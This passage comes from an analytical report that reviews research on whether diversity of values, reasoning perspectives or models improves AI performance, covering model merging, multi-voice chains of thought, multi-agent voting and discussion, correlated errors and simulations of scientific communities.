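Averaging can even help by suppressing disagreement. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) merged several of the reward models used in RLHF. According to slides from Google DeepMind, the reward models learnt from the same set of preferences with different training settings. In a summarisation test, a language model trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The method is meant to overcome inconsistency in people's preferences, which is nearly the opposite of preserving diverse values.

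Only one of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of merge. Rame and colleagues trained two captioning models on each of two rewards, using different random seeds. Merging two models with the same reward mostly reduced random variation, while merging across rewards produced a much wider range of compromises. Doing both worked better still. But they scored every model on the same two rewards used in training. A model trained partly on the second reward will naturally do better on it, so we can't tell from this comparison which merge was more capable. They suspect that merges sometimes beat models trained on the combined reward because averaging reduces variance.

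No study found for this report compares merges of models that share values with merges of models that have different values on a separate test of ability. Researchers could do this by training two models on one set of values and two on another, using a different random seed for each model in a pair. They would then merge models within and across the pairs and give every merge the same tests of mathematics, programming and forecasting. The original models would need similar scores before merging, since a merge can look better simply because the models it combines were better.

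The experiment would also have to control for the fact that averaging can move models back towards their common starting point. If fine-tuning moves two models the same distance from the start, but in directions at right angles, their average is 29% closer to the start than either parent is. If training on the two sets of values changes some weights in opposite directions, those changes cancel, and the average is closer still. Merging models with opposing political values might therefore recover forgotten skills because the merged model has lost much of what either side's training taught it. To test for this, the researchers could move each parent the same distance back towards the start without merging it, and check whether its scores improve just as much.

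## Do several perspectives at work on one problem improve the answer?

A merged model gives one answer from one set of weights, so its parent models don't give separate answers that could conflict. Developers can instead keep perspectives separate during the work, either as different lines of thought within one model's reasoning or as several models working in a team. Both often produce better answers than a single quick attempt, but they use more computing power.

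### Voices in a chain of thought

The best-known evidence from inside a single model comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who argued in their essay that intelligence comes from interacting perspectives. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary post-trained models built on the same base models.

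Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each chain of thought and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to another approach, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and answer, 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. For QwQ-32B, the corresponding gaps were 46, 38 and 34 points.

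Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain contained and assigned every word to one of them. It filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and described its expertise. In one chemistry problem, it found five voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. Overall, the voices in the reasoning models differed more in expertise than those in the ordinary models, much more in agreeableness and neuroticism, and less in conscientiousness.

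To check the method, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it can tell real speakers apart, but a chain of thought may have only one speaker. For example, the method counts the phrase "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but one person checking a sum might write the same thing.

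This part of the study is also correlational. Training a model to reason changes many things at once, and any of them could explain its higher accuracy. Kim, Lai and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which conversational behaviour accounts for part of the advantage, but such a model assumes the direction of cause and effect. Training can make a behaviour more common without that behaviour improving the answers. A later study of reasoning models makes this distinction in its title, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026).

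This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can reduce the range of problems a model solves over many attempts. They compared separate attempts, while Kim, Lai and colleagues looked within each attempt. A model could try three approaches in every attempt at a problem, but use the same three each time.

### Changing the conversation

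Kim, Lai and colleagues also ran experiments that can show cause and effect. In the first, they analysed an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can interpret. They picked out a feature that is active on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from a game called Countdown. In one such puzzle, the player must combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, and a correct solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

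Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours and activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise.

The intervention therefore raised both accuracy and the diversity of voices, but this doesn't establish that the diversity raised the accuracy. The model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, and in Countdown a model that keeps checking and trying again will often eventually find a solution. In the researchers' path analysis, about a fifth of the gain came through checking and three similar strategies, and the source of the rest wasn't identified. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped by only about 4 points more than strengthening a non-conversational one,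 so something about surprise seems to matter more than conversation in general. To isolate the effect of perspectives, researchers would have to increase the number of voices while keeping the number of checks the same.

In the other experiments, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained models. They first trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicting views became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then became rarer as the model learnt to reach answers with fewer shifts.

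They then gave copies of two small models the same kind of training, but first taught some copies with dialogues between several characters and others with reasoning in a single voice. Both sets of examples covered the same problems and reached correct answers.

| Model and training step | Prepared with dialogues | Prepared with a single voice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
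| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

This is the study's best causal evidence that reasoning in several voices helps, because the researchers varied the form of the examples and kept the problems fixed. The benefit may mainly be faster learning, since an unprepared Qwen model eventually caught up with the one that had learnt from dialogues, but the Llama gap was still wide at step 150. The benefit wasn't confined to arithmetic, as models prepared with Countdown dialogues also learnt to spot fabricated political headlines faster than unprepared ones. All the models had 3 billion parameters, and a search found no direct replication.

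### Do the voices have different values?

Perspectives can differ in personality and expertise but share the same values. An agreeable chemist and a disagreeable one can both want the same molecule, and every voice working on a Countdown puzzle aims for the same number. The closest thing to a difference in values appeared when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One voice proposed livelier wording, and another objected that it added an idea the original lacked. Liveliness and faithfulness are different standards for a good sentence. However, Kim, Lai and colleagues didn't measure differences of this kind, and a rewritten sentence can't be checked against a correct answer to test whether they help.

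Developers can also assign characters to copies of a model. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) gave copies of four small models a gender, age, ethnicity and type of occupation. In "flat" teams, three, five or seven copies debated a question and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and made the final decision. Accuracy was lower than in matching teams without these personas, by an average of 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in hierarchical ones.

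Flat teams with personas did worse on questions about common sense and social situations but better at recognising veiled hate speech, where experience of different social groups might help. However, a demographic label is a crude way to produce a perspective or a set of values, and every team member still reasoned with the same weights.

### Choosing among a team's answers

Different models have different weights and at least partly different training, so a mixed team should offer more variety than one model playing several roles. Whether the team benefits depends on how well the final answer is selected from the ones it produces. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev call this the selection bottleneck and derive how good the selection has to be for the team to benefit.

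Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, and O the average quality of the best answer to each problem. Let s be the selector's skill, where 0 means picking at random and 1 means always picking the best. They assume that the quality of the chosen answer rises in a straight line between these extremes:

Q = (1 − s)M + sO.

The rival is a team of copies of one strong model with average quality μ. They assume that its answers are so alike that even a perfect selector gains nothing from choosing among them. The two teams are equally good when Q = μ, which gives the threshold

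s* = (μ − M)/(O − M).

The mixed team wins only if the selector's skill, s, is above the threshold s*. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 on average, so that M = 70. They do well on different problems, and the best of their three answers averages 90. Against copies of the strongest model, s* is (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5. The mixed team scores 86 with a selector whose skill is 0.8, but only 76 with one whose skill is 0.3, which is less than the strongest model scores alone.

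The assumption that extra copies add nothing is doubtful, because a single model's pass@k can rise considerably with more attempts. If the best of three answers from the strongest model averages 86, the uniform team scores 80 + 6s and the mixed team 70 + 20s, so the mixed team does better only when s is above about 0.71, rather than 0.5. If the best of three averages 90, the mixed team can't do better even with a perfect selector.

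Maryanskyy and colleagues compared a mixed team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a uniform team of three copies of Opus on 42 tasks, including programming, logic, fiction and policy analysis. The table shows how often each team's final answer beat a single answer from Opus, where 0.5 means the team and the single answer did equally well.

| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
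|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick an answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus, judges pick an answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, another model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

In the first two rows, the original judges had also picked the winning answers, so they were partly confirming their own choices. With independent judges, the mixed team's advantage over the uniform team shrank by about two-thirds but didn't disappear. Both teams wrote three answers and used the same selection procedure, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference.

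The advantage may still have little to do with diversity. If the judges preferred Gemini's answers to Opus's, a team that included Gemini would win by picking Gemini's, and a developer could do as well by using Gemini alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues leave the comparison between the team and its strongest member to future work. In an unplanned comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate to 0.929, or 0.726 with the independent judges. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how each model does by itself. The win rates also measure other models' preferences, not whether an answer is correct.

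### Models that make the same mistakes

Tests with known answers allow a stricter comparison. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible team of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. In every team, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the team's majority vote rarely scored higher than its best member.

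| Test | Teams whose vote beat their best member | Average change from the best member's score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (combining facts from documents) | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

The two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one. In practice, nobody knows for certain which member is best. When Kim used half the questions to identify the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote beat that member in more teams than before, but still in only 16%, 13% and 3% of them.

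A simple count shows why shared mistakes are so costly. Let B be the best member's accuracy, D the average share of questions that a pair of members both get wrong, and F the share that all three get wrong. Adding up the three pairs' joint failures counts every question in F three times, so at least two members fail on a share 3D − 2F of the questions. The vote therefore gains

1 − B − 3D + 2F

over the best member. With B = 80%, D = 10% and F = 8%, the vote scores 86% and gains 6 points. If D rises to 15% and F to 10%, the vote scores 75% and loses 5 points, although the best member is as good as before.

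Kim also found that, across teams, one natural measure of diversity, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a correlation of at least 0.967 with the members' average error rate. A developer who used it to pick the most diverse team would mostly be picking the weakest models.

Language models tend to fail on the same questions, and they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, about 6 points below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a method that always picked a correct answer when a model gave one would have beaten the best model by almost 8 points.

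*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. This makes it harder to build a team that is both strong and varied, because accurate models tend to share mistakes.

A developer also cannot reliably find different errors by looking for answers that differ in meaning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared two measures of how much models differ. After controlling for the models' ability, it found that distance in meaning predicted shared failures weakly or not at all. A measure of differences in the process that seems to generate the models' outputs did only modestly better, partly because the models differed so little.

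### Picking models that complement one another

Some teams do better than you would expect from their members' accuracy alone. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, chose teams of three from 11 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their method scores a possible team mainly on its members' accuracy. It adds smaller bonuses if the members fail on different questions and if they spread their probabilities differently over the possible answers.

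Teng and colleagues found that the strongest models tended to be the most similar, and that their method for choosing teams of models sometimes replaced one of them with a slightly weaker model that made different mistakes. Across seven multiple-choice tests, the teams it chose averaged 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams of the three most accurate models. The whole gain came from three tests, where it averaged 1.87 points. On the other four, the method also chose the three most accurate models. On six further tests, the average gain was 0.31 points.

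To match the number of answers, Teng and colleagues also took three from the best single model and combined them by a vote. This averaged 71.94%, about 3.6 points below the complementary team. That is fairly good evidence for mixing models. However, the team also had a better way to combine its answers, a program trained to weigh its members' probabilities. Simply averaging the probabilities still gave the team 75.45%, but that also uses more information than counting votes.

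In this study, diversity means that models make different errors when graded against the same answer key. Accuracy still mattered most, and three models chosen at random scored no higher than three answers from the best model.

### When the models talk to each other

Discussion could in principle improve on voting, because a member with the right answer can explain it to the others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models discuss each question for four rounds before a final vote. They used 100 questions from each of five tests.

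| Test | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Discussion always did better than the plain vote, but the teams never beat their best member, despite using several times as much computing power. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their expert by as much as 41.1%. That figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28% and would have scored 47.5% by following whichever member was right on each question. The team scored only one point below the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

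When the researchers told each team which member had the most expertise on each question, the teams overtook the best single model on four of the five tests. A real team wouldn't have this information, since the researchers identified the expert from the members' results. Still, the improvement confirms that the teams had useful knowledge that discussion alone did not bring out.

A team can do worse than its best-informed member. In an older task from psychology, a team imagines being stranded on the moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the official reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams' errors were 79% larger than this expert's, and 82% larger when the others knew who the expert was. In one discussion, the expert explained that the team didn't need to rank a heating unit higher, because they would be on the sunlit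 side and their suits controlled temperature. Another member acknowledged these points but proposed moving it up as a compromise.

In two of the three psychology tasks, teams made larger errors when their members proposed such compromises more often, and smaller errors when they deferred to the expert more often. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. But compromising also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

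Pappu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models too agreeable to stick to a minority view, though they didn't compare post-trained models with base models. If they are right, alignment training could weaken a team by making its members give way too easily, even without narrowing any member's values.

A longer conversation doesn't necessarily bring in new ideas either. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three models talk for up to 1,000 rounds without giving them a topic. The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages stayed close to where it began and narrowed over time. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. None of the 13 types of remedy tested, including groups drawn from different model families, reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas.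 A single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, so conformity between members probably isn't the only cause.

These groups had no problem to solve, so their convergence isn't evidence of lower competence. A team ought to converge once it has found the right answer. The risk is that it converges too early, which Kong and colleagues didn't test. Different models also converged on partly different positions. For instance, DeepSeek-V3's language became more collectivist and Phi-4's more individualist.

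### Teams and single models at equal cost

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison at equal token use. They count all the tokens a team produces and calculate how many copies of the model could have worked independently with the same total. They then test whether the team beats three baselines: one copy, a majority vote among that number of copies, and pass@n, which counts a problem as solved if any of the copies gets it right. No method of choosing among independent answers can score above pass@n, because it can't pick a correct answer if none of the copies gave one. A team that scores above pass@n must therefore have gained something from working together.

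Three published ways of organising a team, including debate, did not beat a vote that used the same amount of compute on any of six tests where all members saw the same information. On graduate-level science questions, four copies of a 27-billion-parameter model debated for two rounds and scored 89.9%, which was not significantly better than one copy working alone. He and colleagues observe that when everyone has already read the whole question, a message mostly repeats what its reader knows. The vote was beaten by a method in which a larger model reviewed the members' answers and picked one, which again suggests that a good selector helps more than discussion.

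Teams did much better when each member knew something the others didn't. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions, the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong choice, and each member also holds some of the facts needed to correct it. The table gives results for four copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, with token use measured as the number of independent copies that could run on the same number of tokens.

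| What the members exchange | Accuracy | Cost | Pass@n at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and arguments, for two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Their own facts, with comments attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Only their own facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

Members who shared only their facts scored far above pass@n and used the least compute. They also scored slightly above the 94.2% of a single model that had all the facts and the same budget. Members who exchanged arguments tended to adopt one another's conclusions, which rested on incomplete evidence. Comments attached to the facts could mislead even a member who held every fact.

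All four members were copies of one model, so differences in values or training cannot explain the gain. The equivalent in the welfare forecast would be four analysts with the same politics and methods, each holding data from a different country. They would gain a great deal by pooling their data.

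## Does diversity of values help, as distinct from diversity of methods?

A group can benefit from diverse methods or information even when its members share the same values. Four analysts who pool their data would gain just as much if they all voted for the same party, and the solvers in Hong and Page's theorem all score solutions with the same value function, V. Most of the evidence that diversity helps problem solvers comes from groups like these, whose members agree about what they want. When members want different things, one member's improvement can be another's loss, and the theorem no longer applies.

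### When solvers disagree about what is better

Suppose Ana and Ben take turns improving an engine design. Ana scores designs by fuel economy, Ben by power, and neither will make a change that lowers their own score.

| Design | Fuel economy | Power | Ana moves to | Ben moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | a | b |
| b | 1/4 | 1/2 | a | b |
| c | 1 | 1 | c | c |

Design c is the best by both standards, and from every other design, someone can find one they consider better. With a single value function, the group would eventually reach c, because every move would raise the same number and the group could never return to a design it had left. With two value functions, Ben can move from a to b for more power, Ana can move back to a for better economy, and they can repeat this forever without trying c. Thompson's counterexample to the theorem also contains a cycle, but it requires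 two solutions with equal values. No two designs here tie by either standard, so ruling out ties would not prevent this cycle.

Giving each engineer a veto would end the cycle, but the group would be stuck with whatever design it started from, because Ana would block the move from a and Ben would block the move from b. A deadline would work no better. Working alone, Ana averages 2/3 on fuel economy over the three starting points. With Ben, the average is still 2/3 if Ana has the last turn, and 1/2 if Ben does. A colleague who shared Ana's aim but knew how to get from a to c would raise the average to 1.

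However, the disagreement becomes useful if we change the table so that Ana can get from b to c. Alone, she is still stuck at a, because b has worse fuel economy. But if Ben moves the design to b to gain power, Ana can then take it to c. Nobody who cared only about fuel economy would have made Ben's move. So different values can help a search get past a dead end, although they don't guarantee it. Programmers can get a similar benefit without any difference in values by using simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end.

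### Different ends and different means

In *The Difference*, Page distinguishes fundamental preferences, which are about outcomes, from instrumental preferences, which are about how to achieve them. People who want the same outcome may still have different instrumental preferences because they have different beliefs about how the world works. For example, two ministers who both want to reduce poverty might disagree about raising the minimum wage. Page thinks that different beliefs of this kind can be useful, while different fundamental preferences make it harder for a group to choose.

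He also argues that different fundamental preferences help indirectly. People learn the skills that help them get what they want, so people who want different things tend to learn different skills. Someone who worries about pollution might study chemistry, and someone who worries about unemployment might study labour markets. They would bring different methods to a shared problem, even one unrelated to pollution or jobs.

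In *Making the Difference*, an article adapted from the book, Page (2007) likewise writes that values, identities and cultures influence how people see the world. But he adds that a new perspective is most useful when it contains information relevant to the problem. For example, an engineer who wants a car to use less fuel will probably get good ideas from thinking about the weight of its parts, but not their colour.

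This argument applies less well to copies of a language model. The indirect benefit comes from years of choosing what to learn, but writing different values into the prompts of ten copies doesn't teach them anything new. All ten have the same weights, so the values can affect only which existing skills each copy uses. Post-training the copies on different values could have a larger effect, but only if it also taught them different skills.

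### A simulated community with different standards

Disagreement about values can therefore block a search or widen it. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated a community of scientists to find out when such disagreement helps. They use "evaluative diversity" to mean that people judge the same ideas by different but equally legitimate standards. One of their examples is research on photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of it in 1843 to improve crop production, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists with other aims adapted parts of earlier models for use in their own models.

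In the simulation, a research approach is a string of yes-or-no choices. Each choice gets a score from 0 to 1 that depends on the choice itself and on K others, and the value of the approach is the average of these scores. The baseline setting has ten choices, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible approaches. K is 5, so each choice and the five others that affect its score can be combined in 2^6 = 64 ways, and an agent's standard consists of 10 × 64 = 640 scores.

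The agents' values differ when they disagree about some of these scores. Each score has a probability d of being controversial. All the agents use the same number for a score unless it is controversial, in which case the simulation draws between two and r different numbers and assigns one to each agent at random. In the baseline setting r is 5, so two agents agree on about a third of the controversial scores by chance. At d = 0.3, a typical pair of agents therefore disagrees on only about a fifth of all 640 scores.

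Thirty agents start from random approaches. At every step, each agent reverses one of its choices and keeps the change if its own score for the approach rises. It then looks at the approaches that its contacts have shared, and adopts the best of them if it prefers that one to its own. Michelini and Osorio varied two features of this communication:

- Agents are in contact either with everyone or only with their two neighbours on a ring.
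- Agents share either just the approach they currently use or also the one they have most recently tried, even if they rejected it.

They ran each combination of settings 500 times, for 150 steps each time. They measured a community's success by averaging the scores its members gave their own final approaches, with each member using its own standard.

Uniform communities did better on the ring than when everyone was in contact, because full contact led them to settle quickly on the same approach, often a mediocre one. Sharing rejected ideas made almost no difference, since an idea that one agent rejected was no use to the others either.

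Diverse communities needed the opposite conditions. When everyone was in contact and shared rejected ideas, they outperformed even the uniform communities on the ring once d reached about 0.3. Michelini and Osorio attribute this to "proxy serendipity", in which one agent finds something valuable to another while looking for something else. Suppose an agent at 011 tries 111, dislikes it and settles on 010. If 111 is the best approach by a colleague's standard, the colleague benefits only by hearing about the rejected attempt. On a ring, the news might have to pass through a third agent, who won't adopt 111 or pass it on if they dislike it too.

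The advantage also depended on other settings. At d = 0.3, the uniform community did better if there were at most two opinions on each controversial score, and the diverse one did better if there could be up to ten. Uniform communities were ahead for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps. Increasing K, which makes the problem more complex, hurt uniform communities more than diverse ones with dense communication.

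### The same community judged by one standard

A benchmark scores every agent by the same answer key rather than by the agent's own standard, so Michelini and Osorio's other measure of success is closer to a test of competence. They picked one agent at random, treated its standard as the correct one and scored every agent's approach by it. The agents still searched according to their own standards. Dense communication still helped diverse communities, but they never outperformed uniform ones on this measure, and they did worse as diversity increased. Michelini and Osorio note that the model was not meant for problems with a single correct standard.

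However, this measure averages the scores of all members, and most of them are aiming at something else. A developer could instead use only the answer from the agent whose standard is correct. Because the simulation picks that agent at random, its expected score equals the community's average when each member is scored by its own standard. That average was higher in diverse, well-connected communities than in uniform ones. So the average member of a diverse group does worse on the benchmark, but a member that is trying to do well on it does better, because it can use ideas that others tried for their own reasons. Michelini and Osorio similarly argue that individual scientists may achieve more by their own standards when their colleagues have different ones.

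This is the best theoretical argument that different values can improve performance on a task with one correct standard. But the uniform community is a weak opponent. Its 30 agents make 4,500 trials in 150 steps, more than four times the number of possible approaches. If they divided up the list, each would have to check only about 34 approaches, and they would be certain to find the best one. They fail because they gather at one approach and keep trying the same ten changes to it. (This shortcut wouldn't work in some of the other settings, where 15 choices give 32,768 approaches.)

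Agents that shared values but searched in different ways might avoid the same trap. The simulation doesn't include such a group, so we can't tell whether different values would help more than different methods.

The simulation also leaves out the effort of sharing ideas. An agent in contact with everyone can hear about 58 approaches in one step and score them all instantly, but a language model would use computing power to assess each one. Developers can share failures more easily than scientists can, though. Scientists get little credit for reporting ideas that didn't work, whereas a developer can record everything that a group of agents tries.

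### Language-model agents with different values

Researchers have begun to give different values to language-model agents. Their experiments mostly measure how the agents talk, survive or represent people, rather than how well they solve problems.

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, each a copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of ten basic values, which include benevolence, power, security and tradition. The model wrote stories about ethical dilemmas, and each agent drew its values from such stories. The agents then talked freely for 25 rounds, and each proposed two rules for a community constitution.

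Huang and colleagues report that communities with a balanced mix of values scored higher than communities with similar values, which scored higher than agents with no assigned values. The score combined the depth of conversation, the quality of the rules and "safety resilience". They refer to a separate file for the charts behind these comparisons. They write in the abstract that extreme diversity causes instability, but in the results they describe scores that keep rising up to the most diverse groups.

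The clearest figures concern the content of the rules. Nearly 90% of the rules from agents without assigned values emphasised cooperation and the common good. Among agents with assigned values the share was 80.3%, and another 15.7% of the rules emphasised individual rights and fair procedure. The greater variety doesn't necessarily make for a better constitution. The agents without assigned values also had less to talk about, so their shallower conversations may show the benefit of having any values at all, rather than diverse ones. Huang and colleagues describe value diversity as a new axis of AI capability, but the experiment included no tasks with correct answers.

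*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly measured the stability of a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in three factories and had to consume about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. They could also give resources away, attack one another or add new members. Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values at a time, varying the share of agents affected from none to all.

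Weakening benevolence or security soon made the population collapse, and strengthening the desire for power kept it low. Survival tended to improve as more agents prioritised benevolence, which suggests that a community where all agents do so fares better than a mixed one. However, the mixed communities combined agents given a particular value prompt with agents given none, so this didn't test opposing values. The results show that the choice of values can greatly affect a group, whether or not those values are diverse.

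The measure closest to competence in the experiment was average output per resident. It fell from about 1.3 to 1.2 as benevolence became more common, and rose with the desire for power. But the factories together could produce at most 25 units a day, so a community that lost members could have a higher output per survivor without anyone getting better at the work.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured representativeness. They told five agents that they came from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and gave each of them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. The difference between two agents' answers, x and y, is

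√Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²,

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k. Xu and colleagues averaged this over all pairs of agents and put it on a scale from 0 to 100. If two agents were one step apart on every question with four ordered options, their difference would be 33.

The most common human answers in the five countries had a diversity of 44.07. Of the 18 systems in which all five agents used the same language model, the most diverse used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 36.12. Some of that diversity may be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues estimated that random variation in a model's answers could by itself produce a score of 7 to 15. More capable models weren't reliably more diverse. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 25.06, while the smaller, older GPT-5 mini scored 31.43.

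Using different models for different countries added at most 1.65 points to the best score. Letting the agents see one another's answers reduced diversity by an average of 1.27 points, and further rounds didn't restore it.

The agents in more diverse systems didn't represent their assigned countries more accurately either. Across the 18 systems, the correlation between diversity and how closely each agent matched its country was only −0.12, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. A system's agents can disagree a lot without reproducing the disagreements found among people. Gemini's agents differed from one another the most but matched their countries relatively poorly, while Grok 3's matched their countries well but were too similar to one another.

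Xu and colleagues also asked agents to choose four of 13 public projects to fund. Agents in a high-diversity system voted for a broader range of projects than those in a low-diversity one. The two systems represented different countries, so the researchers don't attribute the result to diversity itself. Spreading money more widely is better only if people want that.

### Did the agents really have different values?

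All three experiments relied mainly on prompts to give agents their values, and prompts often fail to do so. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters from real responses to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2% to 7% changed substantially over repeated conversations.

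Zhang and colleagues checked their prompts with questionnaires, but Atif and colleagues point out that a questionnaire measures the values an agent states in isolation, which it may not express when someone argues with it. Tang, Pan and colleagues also report, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, that models' rankings of values are unstable. If half the members of a supposedly diverse team share the model's default values, poor results are weak evidence about whether value diversity helps. Good results might come from the extra detail in the prompts rather than from diverse values.

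### Tasks where values are part of the answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether an elderly parent should move in with the family or into a care home. The answer depends partly on facts, such as the cost and the parent's health. It also depends on how much the family values duty, privacy and independence, which people in different cultures will weigh differently.

Suppose that, for families in similar circumstances, living together would suit 60% and a care home would suit 40%. The usefulness of a model's advice depends on how the model uses its range of values:

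- A model that always recommends living together gives suitable advice to 60% of families.
- A model that gives the two recommendations at random, in the same proportions as the population, suits only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.
- A model that finds out what each family cares about, and advises accordingly, could suit nearly all of them.

Advice improves when a model matches it to the person, which requires the model to reason from more than one set of values. Representing the population's values isn't enough. Michelini and Osorio's main measure is the right one for this task because each family judges the result by its own standard. The case for preserving diverse values is good here, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that current systems represent too narrow a range.

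A model that preserves diverse values is better at serving people, but it isn't necessarily better at solving problems. For example, if a test asks whether it is wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger, someone has to decide which answer earns the point. A model that shares that person's values will score higher than one that gives several defensible answers. If users with different values marked the test, the order might reverse, as it did when Michelini and Osorio changed their measure.

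Questions about what people value can have checkable answers. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, tested predictions of a person's survey answers. For such questions, knowledge of diverse values is knowledge of the subject.

### Tasks where the answer doesn't depend on values

Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on the values of the person who wrote it. On tasks like proving theorems, different values can help only by changing what a group tries. Ben's detour helped Ana in this way, and rejected ideas helped in the same way in Michelini and Osorio's simulation. In both cases, someone with the right standard had to recognise the useful result.

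Giving programming agents different goals could lead to better code, but those goals needn't come from different moral or political values. A developer might ask one agent to make a program fast, another to make it short and a third to make it easy to read. While simplifying the code, the third agent might find a faster method that an agent working only on speed would have missed. The developer could then time the versions that passed all the tests and keep the fastest. It is hard to see why political disagreement between the agents, over immigration for example, would help them find a faster algorithm.

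To test whether the values themselves help, researchers would need to compare a group with different values to a group with shared values and deliberately varied methods. Each group would have to share its failed attempts and use the same checker to choose an answer. If the group with different values did no better, developers could get the same benefit by varying the methods directly.

The effect of immigration on support for welfare spending is a more promising subject, because people's values may influence what they look for. A supporter of immigration might look for benefits, and an opponent for harms, that the other would overlook. Their combined list of possible effects could be more complete than either person's, but they would still need to estimate the size of each effect.

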